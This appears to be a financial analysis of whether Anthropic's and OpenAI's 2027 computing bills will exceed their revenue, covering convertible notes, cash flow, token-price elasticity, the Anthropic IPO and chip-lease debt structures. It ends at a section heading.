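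Some companies, including Anthropic, carry such notes at fair value, an estimate of what they would sell for today. The company in the example would now report a debt of $300 and a loss of $200, although it has paid nothing. If the investor converts, the company issues ten new shares and the debt disappears. The other shareholders bear the cost, because they now own a smaller part of the company.

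In Anthropic's third quarter, changes of this kind came to $21.9 billion, or 94 percent of the net loss. They covered the convertible notes and some similar instruments, and Anthropic attributed them mainly to its own rising valuation. Amazon holds all of the outstanding notes, according to Cape Fear Advisors. On September 30, Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion and Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion. The $15.7 billion difference is almost as much as Anthropic's revenue for the quarter, but it doesn't affect either company's cash.

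In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash.

This makes the net loss a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills. The loss grew because investors thought the company was worth more. If its valuation collapsed while the notes were outstanding, Anthropic would report a large accounting gain just as raising money became harder. The notes would require cash only if Amazon wanted repayment instead of shares, which makes little sense while the shares are worth much more than the loan.

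### Anthropic's cash

Tully reports that Anthropic's operating cash flow was $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026. Capital expenditure was $482 million, which left about $3.45 billion. Anthropic therefore had no funding gap in that period, even after paying for its computing.

That result was partly due to favorable timing. Operating cash flow was $4.6 billion better than the operating result, a loss of $693 million. Non-cash costs explain about half of the difference, and the rest probably came from interest on the company's savings and from when customers paid and bills fell due. A timing benefit can reverse later, so the first half of 2026 isn't a reliable base for 2027.

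On September 30, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. That is about twice the contractual payments due over the following 12 months, and it doesn't include the money from November's share sale. Even a large funding gap in 2027 would not by itself leave Anthropic unable to pay.

Operating cash flow may also become less informative. Tully says Anthropic now sometimes buys chips instead of renting them, and installs them in data centers that other companies run. He puts chips and related equipment at around 80 percent of a data center's cost. Buying chips moves money from computing payments (C) to equipment and debt (K) in the funding gap formula, so Anthropic could report healthy operating cash flow in 2027 and still spend more than it takes in.

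### Testing the prediction on Anthropic

Taking $80 billion as a rough figure for the 2027 bill, the three possible meanings of the prediction give very different results.

The prediction will almost certainly come true if it means that commitments will exceed operating cash flow. Anthropic's operations generated less than $4 billion in cash in half a year, and nobody expects them to generate $80 billion in 2027. But this comparison counts the computing bill twice, so it shows almost nothing about the company's health.

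If the prediction means that Anthropic's commitments will exceed its revenue, that revenue would have to stay below $80 billion in 2027. That is an average of $20 billion a quarter, only 18 percent above the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic's growth would have to nearly stop.

The third version, a funding gap, is harder to judge because it depends on Anthropic's other costs. In the second quarter the company spent $5.6 billion on computing, and its adjusted operating costs were about $9.4 billion, so everything else cost roughly $3.8 billion. If those other costs average $5 billion a quarter in 2027, Anthropic would need about $100 billion from customers that year to avoid a gap, or $25 billion a quarter, which is 47 percent above the third-quarter figure. If it also kept buying $5 billion of short-term computing each quarter on top of its scheduled payments, it would need $120 billion.

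| Meaning of the prediction | True if Anthropic's 2027 revenue is below |
| --- | --- |
| Commitments exceed operating cash flow | Almost any plausible figure |
| Commitments exceed cash from customers | $80 billion |
| Funding gap, with scheduled computing only | $100 billion |
| Funding gap, with continued short-term computing | $120 billion |

For comparison, four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $68 billion. These thresholds assume customers pay immediately, and the figure for other costs is a guess. They still show that the strongest version of the prediction requires a sharp slowdown at Anthropic, while a funding gap could appear even if sales grow quite well.

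### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI submitted a draft registration statement on June 8, 2026, a week after Anthropic did, according to PitchBook (2026). The filing was confidential, so regulators could review OpenAI's accounts but the public could not. Outsiders have to rely on remarks by executives, figures that investors pass to reporters, and announcements by suppliers.

CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI used up about $8 billion of cash in 2025, on revenue of about $13 billion. Its annualized revenue has since reached $40 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $68 billion annualized, though the two figures may be from different months.

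No comparable public figure exists for OpenAI's cash holdings. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because Groundbreaker's claim that OpenAI would run out of money in early 2027 without new capital depends on the company's starting balance as much as on its bills.

### Signed contracts and announced plans

OpenAI's deals also vary widely in how binding they are. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon had contracts to supply it with computing and could plan around the income. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had signed a contract to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. Microsoft announced in October that OpenAI had committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with OpenAI in November.

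The agreement with Nvidia was much less binding. In September 2025 the two companies announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion a gigawatt, that would cost about $410 billion, more than the Oracle contract. But companies that sign a letter of intent normally owe each other nothing if they drop the plan. Two months after the announcement, Nvidia warned shareholders that the companies might never sign a final agreement.

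A total that includes both the Oracle contract and the Nvidia letter combines an obligation to pay with a plan. The difference matters for the 2027 prediction because only signed contracts can force OpenAI to pay for computing it doesn't want.

The Oracle contract is the best public evidence that OpenAI's bill will jump in 2027. If Oracle supplied the same computing capacity every year, OpenAI would owe $60 billion in the first year. The actual figure is probably lower, since suppliers usually open large sites in stages.

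### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the 57 percent difference between them is not necessarily a cut.

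Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year. If the newer figure covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it is $120 billion a year. On that reading, the yearly pace fell by about 31 percent, a little over half the percentage drop in the totals. If OpenAI always meant to spend most of the $1.4 trillion after 2030, it may have cut its plans for this decade by even less.

The figures also aren't directly comparable, because Altman's total included plans as well as contracts, while the $600 billion is a spending target. The contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon alone add up to $588 billion. Some of those payments may fall after 2030, so the match with $600 billion could be a coincidence. But it is consistent with OpenAI having scaled back only the plans it had not signed contracts for. If so, the lower target does little to reduce what OpenAI must pay in 2027,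 when the signed contracts begin to take effect.

The target also helps test Groundbreaker's estimate that OpenAI will spend $37 billion on computing in 2026 and $132 billion in 2027. Those two years would use $169 billion of the $600 billion, leaving an average of $144 billion for each of the next three. That is possible, but spending would have to more than triple in 2027 and then grow very little. If spending instead rose from $37 billion by an equal amount each year to reach the same total, it would be about $79 billion in 2027.

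A range of $79 billion to $132 billion is too wide to serve as a forecast, but even the low end is about twice OpenAI's last reported annualized revenue. It also exceeds the $66 billion or less that Groundbreaker's ratio implies for OpenAI's 2027 revenue. The strongest version of the prediction, in which computing costs more than customers pay, therefore looks considerably more likely for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

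The prediction can also refer to the two firms together. Using $80 billion for Anthropic, their combined computing bill for 2027 would be between $159 billion and $212 billion. Their combined annualized revenue was about $108 billion on the latest figures, and it would have to average between 47 and 97 percent above that level during 2027 to cover computing alone. Most of the uncertainty comes from OpenAI.

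### The two firms compared

Anthropic has published a payment schedule and, as a listed company, must now report its revenue and cash flow every quarter. Anyone can therefore check the prediction by comparing its 2027 results with the thresholds above. For OpenAI, the prediction will continue to rest on leaks, executives' remarks and outside estimates until the company publishes its accounts.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
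| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $17.0 billion in the third quarter | About $13 billion in 2025; about $40 billion annualized when last reported |
| Cash flow | $3.93 billion from operations in the first half of 2026 | About $8 billion used in 2025 |
| Cash available | $146.6 billion on September 30, 2026, including a credit line | Not public |
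| Commitments | $900.9 billion through 2045, of which $451.6 billion falls by the end of 2030 | Spending target of about $600 billion by 2030; three large contracts from 2025 total $588 billion |
| Due in 2027 | About $75 billion to $85 billion, or 8 to 9 percent of the total | Perhaps $79 billion to $132 billion, or 13 to 22 percent of the target |
| Quality of the evidence | Good: a securities filing with unaudited quarterly figures, though the calendar-year split is an estimate | Weak: press reports, suppliers' announcements and a newsletter's estimate |

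## Whether revenue can grow fast enough

Anthropic needs roughly $80 billion of revenue in 2027 to cover its scheduled computing payments, and roughly $100 billion to avoid a funding gap. Four quarters like its latest one would bring in $68 billion, so sales have to keep growing. By the autumn of 2026, it had become much harder to tell how fast they would grow.

### The case for fast growth

Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in one year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The growth it still needs looks small by comparison. Revenue of $100 billion in 2027 would be less than one and a half times the current annualized pace.

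Anthropic also made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. But according to the transcript of his February interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei thinks an AI firm makes money when it has underestimated demand, because customers then use computing power that the firm had meant for research. On that view, the second-quarter profit is good evidence that customers wanted more than Anthropic had planned for, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic will earn once all the capacity it has ordered arrives.

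Companies that rent out chips report a shortage too. Michael Intrator, chief executive of the specialist cloud firm CoreWeave, says it is "largely sold out through 2027." *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that prices for older Nvidia chips rose 30 to 50 percent in a quarter and that Oracle renewed expiring contracts at a 20 percent premium. Oracle's chips were in use 97.9 percent of the time.

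Part of this evidence is circular. Oracle has $664 billion of work under contract, and OpenAI's $300 billion contract could account for almost half of it. These orders partly show that frontier AI firms are buying computing power, but it is still unclear whether their own customers will pay for it. The shortage makes over-ordering less risky, though, because firms could easily sublease spare chips.

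Leaders of both companies have predicted much more growth. Amodei said in February that he found it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching trillions of dollars before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, revenue would reach the low hundreds of billions by 2028 and the trillions two years later.

OpenAI has disclosed less about its revenue. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said it was on pace to earn more than Anthropic in 2026. That now looks wrong. Anthropic's revenue will pass $50 billion for the year even if its fourth quarter is no better than its third, while OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $40 billion when last reported. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in June Altman called customers' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

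### The slowdown after July

Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets bigger, but the dollar increase in quarterly revenue also shrank, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

Even 47 percent overstates how fast Anthropic was growing at the end of September. Its annualized revenue was $65 billion at the end of July, or about $5.4 billion a month. At that rate, revenue for the whole quarter would have been about $16.3 billion. Growth in August and September added only about $0.7 billion, so almost all of the third quarter's increase was in place by the end of July.

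SaaStr estimates that Anthropic's revenue grew 3 to 4 percent a month over those two months, though the rate could be slightly above 4 percent depending on how Anthropic calculated the July figure. Between May and July, annualized revenue had risen from $47 billion to $65 billion, or roughly 18 percent a month if the two figures were taken two months apart.

Price cuts explain some of this. AI firms charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of two of its cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, by up to 80 percent, according to *AI交易裂缝扩大* (许). The cut came within three days of the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic released its small model Haiku 5.5 at a price 90 percent lower, to match Luna.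 Anthropic's much more capable Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a typical task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5.

Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Without that reduction, third-quarter growth would have been 52 percent instead of 47. The reduction also accounts for about two-fifths of the drop in dollar growth from the second quarter to the third. The rest must have come from slower growth in use or from customers choosing cheaper models.

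### What Ramp's data can and can't show

The most closely watched monthly evidence comes from Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and bill-paying software. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, uses payments made through Ramp to track what more than 70,000 American businesses spend on AI.

许 reports that spending on tokens hardly grew in August or September, and that a new record in early October was only 1.5 percent above August's peak. Use kept rising throughout. In *The AI boom has a new complication*, Phillips (2026) reports that Kharazian told Axios this was the first time Ramp had seen use grow while spending stayed flat. Growth picked up slightly in October, when token spending rose 2.1 percent for OpenAI and 0.5 percent for Anthropic, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

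Ramp's sample probably understated Anthropic's growth. Going by Anthropic's accounts, its revenue seems to have grown 3 to 4 percent a month in August and September, when Ramp's customers barely raised their spending on AI. The sample leaves out foreign customers and people who pay for their own subscriptions, and it may miss large companies that buy AI models through a cloud provider. These omissions matter even more for OpenAI, which has a huge consumer business.

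Ramp's customers are also unusual. About 56 percent of them pay for AI, while only 22 percent of businesses in a US Census Bureau survey report using it (Сизов, 2026, *Витрати на штучний інтелект на одного працівника в провідних компаніях США впали*). Startups and technology firms are overrepresented among them. These firms took up AI early, so they could also level off early, while slower companies still have most of their growth ahead of them.

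Another problem is that Ramp revises its figures. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the heaviest-spending 1 percent of firms spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July. A month later, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* raised the July figure to $7,976 because more transactions had come in. In the October release it was $9,873, a third higher than the original. August's drop grew from 10 to 13 percent with these revisions, but changes of a few percent in the latest month don't mean much.

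Those top spenders matter because Ramp attributes 80 percent of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic to 1 percent of firms. The data firm YipitData, cited by 许, estimates a lower share for Anthropic. It found that the top 1 percent of customers provided 46 percent of Anthropic's revenue in August, up from 25 percent a year earlier. On either estimate, Anthropic's revenue could fall noticeably if a few hundred companies cut back. Many of the firms in Ramp's top group run on venture capital, so their AI budgets depend partly on whether investors keep funding them.

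SaaStr describes these customers as companies whose agents run around the clock. But *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use is steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, like their other card spending. People apparently still direct most of the work, which limits how much AI a given staff can use. Unattended agents could therefore still add a lot of demand.

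Ramp has raised the alarm before, in 2025, when its *Are we in an AI bubble?* warned that the share of businesses paying for AI had fallen to 43.8 percent that September, the second decline of the year. Growth picked up again by the end of 2025, and the share reached 56.8 percent in October 2026. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that AI spending had grown thirteenfold from January 2025, although people in the industry had confidently expected it to level off as tokens got cheaper. Two or three flat months are therefore weak evidence that growth has stopped for good, although the sums at stake are far larger now than in 2025.

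### Whether cheaper tokens bring in more money

OpenAI and Anthropic can cut prices and still earn more if customers use enough extra tokens in response. Ramp's price index fell 41 percent between March and early September, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. Token use had to rise 69 percent over that period to keep spending level.

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises for each 1 percent fall in price. A small price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers revenue if it is below 1.

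OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, estimates that paid token use on its platform grew 44-fold and spending grew 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while the average price fell 83 percent (EconoTimes, *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell*, 2026). But the measured price elasticity of token use fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four-week comparison, use rose 39 percent and spending didn't rise.

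Elasticity is falling, but Kedrosky (2026) overstates the decline in *Chart of the Day* by presenting it as falling ever closer to zero. At an elasticity of 1.2, price cuts still raise revenue slightly, and flat spending implies an elasticity of about 1. At that level, frontier AI firms do a lot more work for the same revenue when prices fall.

The elasticity estimates also attribute all growth in use to lower prices, even though people use more AI when the models improve or a colleague shows them something new. The drop from 5.5 to 1.2 might mean that customers respond less to price than they did, or that the other sources of growth have slowed.

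Token counts can also mislead. An agent working on a long task rereads much of the same text at every step, and the AI firm can store that text and charge far less for it. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Axios that this is one reason average prices are falling. If he is right, the average has fallen partly because more tokens are billed at the lower rate for stored text, not because firms cut their rates, and some of the growth in token use is agents rereading the same text.

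Budgets may be another reason spending has leveled off. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, spoke to more than 50 business customers and found that AI budgets had become normal by June, but considered reports of drastic cutbacks overstated. If a department has a budget of $10,000 a month and the price of tokens halves, it can use twice as many tokens and still spend $10,000. If many departments did this, use would rise while spending stayed flat, as has happened recently.

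Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, was optimistic in June. He called the growth in spending "Jevons paradox in action" (Fortune, 2026). Token prices had by then fallen more than 90 percent since 2023, and spending had doubled since late 2025. By October he was suggesting that the supposedly unlimited demand for computing might exist only when computing is almost free.

The longer record still supports his earlier view. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, Tunguz (2026) finds that token use in Ramp's data grew 11.1-fold while spending grew 4.7-fold. Tunguz is a venture capitalist, but he treats the question as open. In *Jevons Paradox in AI*, Dubach (2026) argues that token use now rises about as fast as prices fall, so cheaper tokens alone no longer raise revenue. The autumn figures from Ramp and OpenRouter fit that conclusion.

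Revenue growth then has to come from new kinds of work. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The share from customer service and support had grown to 13.3 percent, from 0.8 percent in June. Kharazian doubts this growth will be enough, because answering customers' questions doesn't require the most expensive models. He also expects SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, to push prices down further as it wins corporate customers.

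### How much growth would be enough

Anthropic's payments through 2030 average about $26 billion a quarter, though that figure is too high for 2027. The table starts from revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and applies a constant growth rate from there. The $31 billion column adds $5 billion a quarter to the $26 billion for staff and other running costs.

| Growth per quarter | Quarters until revenue passes $26 billion | Quarters until revenue passes $31 billion | Revenue in 2027 |
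| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 percent | Never | Never | $68 billion |
| 5 percent | 9 | 13 | $81 billion |
| 10 percent | 5 | 7 | $95 billion |
| 20 percent | 3 | 4 | $131 billion |
| 47 percent | 2 | 2 | $287 billion |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue eventually has to exceed $26 billion, which would cover an average quarter's scheduled computing bill but leave nothing for salaries. If Anthropic also kept buying $5 billion of short-term computing each quarter, it would need $36 billion, plus enough for taxes, equipment purchases and debt repayments. If revenue didn't get that high until 2029, Anthropic would have to borrow against it to pay its 2027 bills.

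The growth required for 2027 is modest. Revenue growth of slightly less than 5 percent a quarter would cover the $80 billion of scheduled computing. Avoiding a funding gap would take 11 to 12 percent a quarter, or about 17 percent if Anthropic kept buying short-term computing at the summer's rate.

If Anthropic's revenue grows 3 to 4 percent a month, SaaStr's estimate for August and September, or 9 to 12 percent a quarter, it will total between $93 billion and $104 billion in 2027. That would comfortably cover Anthropic's computing payments, with roughly even odds of covering its other costs too. If revenue grows only 0.5 percent a month, as spending on Anthropic did among Ramp's customers in October, it will total about $72 billion, less than the computing bill alone. The higher range is more likely, since Ramp's data seem to have understated Anthropic's sales in the summer.

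If OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, it would have to grow about 21 percent a quarter to cover even the low estimate of its 2027 computing bill, $79 billion, and about 38 percent a quarter to cover Groundbreaker's estimate of $132 billion. OpenAI may be growing faster than suggested by Ramp's data, which omit most consumer subscriptions, but no public data show growth close to either rate.

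Revenue growth that is far too slow for the industry's needs in 2030 could still be nearly enough for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2027. In *Cooling LLM Spend*, Elliott (2026) estimates that annual revenue from paid AI models is rising by about $120 billion a year. At that pace, it can't reach the $3 trillion a year he thinks the industry needs by 2030. But if OpenAI and Anthropic captured nearly all of the increase, their combined revenue would rise from $108 billion a year now to an average of about $198 billion in 2027. Their combined computing bill for that year is somewhere between $159 billion and $212 billion.

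### Ordering capacity before demand is known

Amodei explained in February why a frontier AI firm can't simply order enough computing capacity for its most optimistic forecast. Anthropic had begun 2026 with about $10 billion of annualized revenue, after growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, annualized revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but Anthropic had to choose its 2027 capacity before knowing whether the growth would continue.

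He considered ordering $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027, for a total commitment of $5 trillion. If revenue came to $800 billion instead of $1 trillion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt." He added that a one-year delay, or fivefold annual growth instead of tenfold, would have the same result.

The arithmetic supports him. If a firm plans for tenfold growth a year and its sales arrive a year late, it has only a tenth of the revenue it planned for. Fivefold growth a year would have taken Anthropic from $10 billion to $250 billion in two years, 25 percent of the bill. A delay does less damage when growth is slower. A firm growing 10 percent per quarter would still have about two-thirds of its planned revenue after a year's delay, a painful shortfall that it might survive with enough savings.

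Amodei said Anthropic had therefore bought enough computing to serve customers in fairly strong growth scenarios, but not enough for another full tenfold increase. He said things "would have to go pretty badly for us to be in financial trouble," because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which he considers less fickle than consumers, and because its profit margins give it a buffer if it buys too much computing. He had the impression that some other companies hadn't done the calculation at all, though he isn't a neutral judge of his competitors.

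So far, events have supported the caution in those early orders. If revenue keeps growing at 3 to 4 percent a month, Anthropic will end 2026 with annualized revenue of just under $80 billion, about eight times the January figure. That is between the fivefold and tenfold cases, and Anthropic still ran short of capacity in the summer. Even with the contracts it has signed since, its payments in late 2027 will run at about a tenth of the trillion-dollar order he rejected.

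His claim about business customers looks weaker. Kharazian told Axios that business spending on AI is "not particularly sticky" and that billions of dollars can move between providers when a new model comes out.

Amodei also described how the margin buffer works, using simplified numbers that he said weren't Anthropic's. A firm pays $100 billion a year for computing, and uses half of it to serve customers and half to train new models. Customers pay the firm $150 billion, so it makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is a third lower than expected, revenue falls to $100 billion and the profit disappears. The firm can use the idle chips for research, but it still owes the full $100 billion for computing.

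In this example, revenue is one and a half times the computing bill. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice what it spent on computing. If revenue grows 10 percent a quarter, the ratio in 2027 will be about 1.2. Keeping it at 1.5 would take $120 billion of revenue, or growth of about 17 percent a quarter.

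## Whether investors and lenders will cover the shortfall

A firm with a funding gap defaults only if it misses a payment, and it can avoid that for years if investors or lenders supply the difference. Young companies often spend more than they earn, as OpenAI did in 2025, because they are building for customers they don't have yet. The 2027 prediction could therefore come true even if both firms pay every supplier. How much it matters depends on how much outside money the two firms need and who will provide it.

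### How much the firms need

Anthropic may need very little money from investors and lenders in 2027. If its sales keep growing 3 to 4 percent a month, its funding gap that year will be about $7 billion at most, and it might have a surplus. If sales grow only 0.5 percent a month, the gap will be about $28 billion.

OpenAI needs much more. It could use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, which are roughly its funding gaps for those years. It has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from an estimated $35 billion in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which draws on reports in the Financial Times and The Information.

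If customers' payments match revenue, OpenAI will spend about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. The gap between spending and revenue shrinks slightly in 2027, but only because revenue is expected to triple. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would need $75 billion in outside funding that year.

Tripling would take growth of about 30 percent a quarter, starting from $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its annualized revenue grew more than 70 percent in that quarter. The increase is presumably from the previous quarter, because 70 percent in a year would be too slow for a company whose yearly revenue is nearly tripling. So OpenAI has recently grown fast enough, but it would have to keep growing quickly for five more quarters.

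The projection also makes it less clear that OpenAI's computing bill will exceed its revenue. Groundbreaker's ratio implied 2027 revenue of less than $66 billion. If Groundbreaker's figure of $37 billion for OpenAI's 2026 computing spending is right, OpenAI's other costs that year would be about $43 billion. If those other costs stayed flat, $102 billion of the 2027 spending would go to computing, almost exactly the projected revenue. This estimate is very rough, but it makes the strongest version of the prediction roughly as likely as not for OpenAI if revenue matches the projection.

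### Selling shares

Anthropic has already raised enough to get through a bad year. In its pricing notice of November 18, Anthropic (2026) offered 956 million new shares at $83 each, worth $79.4 billion. Existing shareholders sold another 24 million shares and received about $2 billion of the $81.3 billion total. The banks running the sale also had 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, which would bring Anthropic another $12.2 billion if they bought them all.

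Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy a further $26 billion of non-voting stock at the IPO price (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Together with the IPO proceeds and the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had available at the end of September, including its unused credit line, this comes to about $252 billion before fees. That is roughly three times Anthropic's estimated computing bill for 2027 and more than half of what it has promised to pay by the end of 2030.

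Investor demand for Anthropic's IPO was strong, but the valuation fell short of early expectations. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and it sold more shares at a higher price. The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that early expectations had been closer to $2 trillion.

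OpenAI is still private, and its latest share sale has gone badly. In March 2026 it announced $122 billion of committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it set out to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, so OpenAI cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. It had raised about $11 billion by early November, and by December it had given investors more time to commit. According to Faisal, one financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client was interested.

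A public listing would give OpenAI access to many more investors. Altman told Fortune in September that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The company is now aiming to list in the first half of 2027. If its bills rise through that year as expected, the listing would come when it most needs the money.

OpenAI's trouble seems to be mainly the price at which it can sell shares. Raising $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation means selling 1.6 percent of the company. At half that valuation, OpenAI could cover the $40 billion gap projected for 2027 by selling 6.4 percent. Existing shareholders would hate that, but the company would survive. It would be in danger if its valuation fell much further, or if nobody wanted to buy shares at any reasonable price.

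OpenAI also may not need all of this money at once. Its projected cash use for 2026 and 2027 totals $85 billion, less than the $122 billion committed in March. That is hard to reconcile with Groundbreaker's claim that OpenAI would run out of cash in early 2027 without new capital. The claim could still be right if OpenAI has not yet received much of the March money, or if it spends far more than it projects.

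### Money from suppliers

The $26 billion from Anthropic's partners would pay for about four months of its 2027 computing. Some of these investors also sell to Anthropic, so part of the money returns to them as revenue. If a supplier buys $1 billion of a customer's shares and the customer spends that money on the supplier's computing, the supplier gets its cash back and reports $1 billion of sales. But it has still paid to provide the computing and has only the shares in return.

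This can be a sensible trade for the supplier, which keeps a large customer and owns part of a company that may become very valuable. But if the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its future sales to that customer. The Bank of England has warned that such circular financing can hide who carries the risk, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

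Suppliers can also help without paying anything at first, by promising to cover some of the losses if an AI firm stops paying its rent. Most of the optimistic case for lending to these firms depends on such promises.

### The case that lenders will keep lending

In August 2026, Epoch AI used Anthropic as a test case for whether a lack of financing would slow the growth of AI computing. Anthropic had announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that plan, including about $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for five data centers to house them.

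Lenders arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so they were lending against expected growth. Anthropic is now much larger, and Epoch AI argues that lenders should therefore be willing to finance much larger projects. Each deal also produces standard contracts and a payment record, which should make the next one easier to arrange. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone hope to use the chip financing as a model for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by 2028, for customers including OpenAI.

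This is good evidence that lenders will pay for new capacity, but much weaker evidence that anyone will cover a funding gap. The lenders' money buys chips and buildings on which Anthropic then owes rent, so the more they finance, the larger Anthropic's future bills become. A frontier AI firm that can't pay the rent needs cash from shareholders, a loan to the company itself or a concession from its supplier. Epoch AI's examples include none of these.

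The argument also depends on help from stronger companies. Google or Broadcom supported all of the nearly $50 billion except the riskiest $4.5 billion of the chip debt.

### How the Broadcom and Apollo deal works

Anthropic wanted more than a gigawatt of tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for AI work, without paying about $35 billion up front. According to Epoch AI, a special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The vehicle uses Anthropic's rent to repay the lenders with interest, and the racks serve as collateral in case Anthropic stops paying.

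Funds managed by Apollo lead the lenders, who also include Blackstone and large banks. The debt has three layers, called tranches, and lenders in the safer tranches get their money back first:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75 percent | Yes |
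| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5 percent | No |

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year as racks arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The debt therefore grows at about the same pace as the equipment that secures it. If the lenders had paid the full amount on the first day and Anthropic had then failed, they would have had a claim on very few chips.

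If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The sale money goes to the senior lenders first. Broadcom then makes up what they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. For a simple illustration, suppose that Anthropic defaults after the lenders have paid out all $34.5 billion but before it has repaid any of the debt:

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
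| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $32 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

Anthropic's rent would pay down the debt over time, so Broadcom's risk would peak and then decline, although the chips would also lose value. The worst time for a default is probably soon after the last racks arrive, currently scheduled for the second half of 2027.

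The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the junior lenders. On $24 billion, that saves about $660 million a year before repayments reduce the debt. Epoch AI treats the difference as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth, since part of it reflects that A2 lenders get paid before the junior ones.

If the rent repaid all the debt in equal installments over five years at about 6 percent interest, it would add roughly $8 billion a year to Anthropic's bill, about a tenth of what the company owes for computing in 2027. The financing makes the $35 billion purchase affordable for Anthropic, which could not have bought the chips outright in early 2026. But Anthropic still has to pay the rent every year, and Broadcom's promise protects only the lenders.

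Anthropic will also need space for the chips, which the data-center company Fluidstack will provide by leasing the five sites from their developers. Google promises to absorb part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, and Google can either cover missed rent and take over the lease or pay to end it. In return, Google got rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Even with this backing, the Lake Mariner debt carries 7.75 percent interest, and Epoch AI suggests that lenders are worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

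### What Hyperion shows about the tenant

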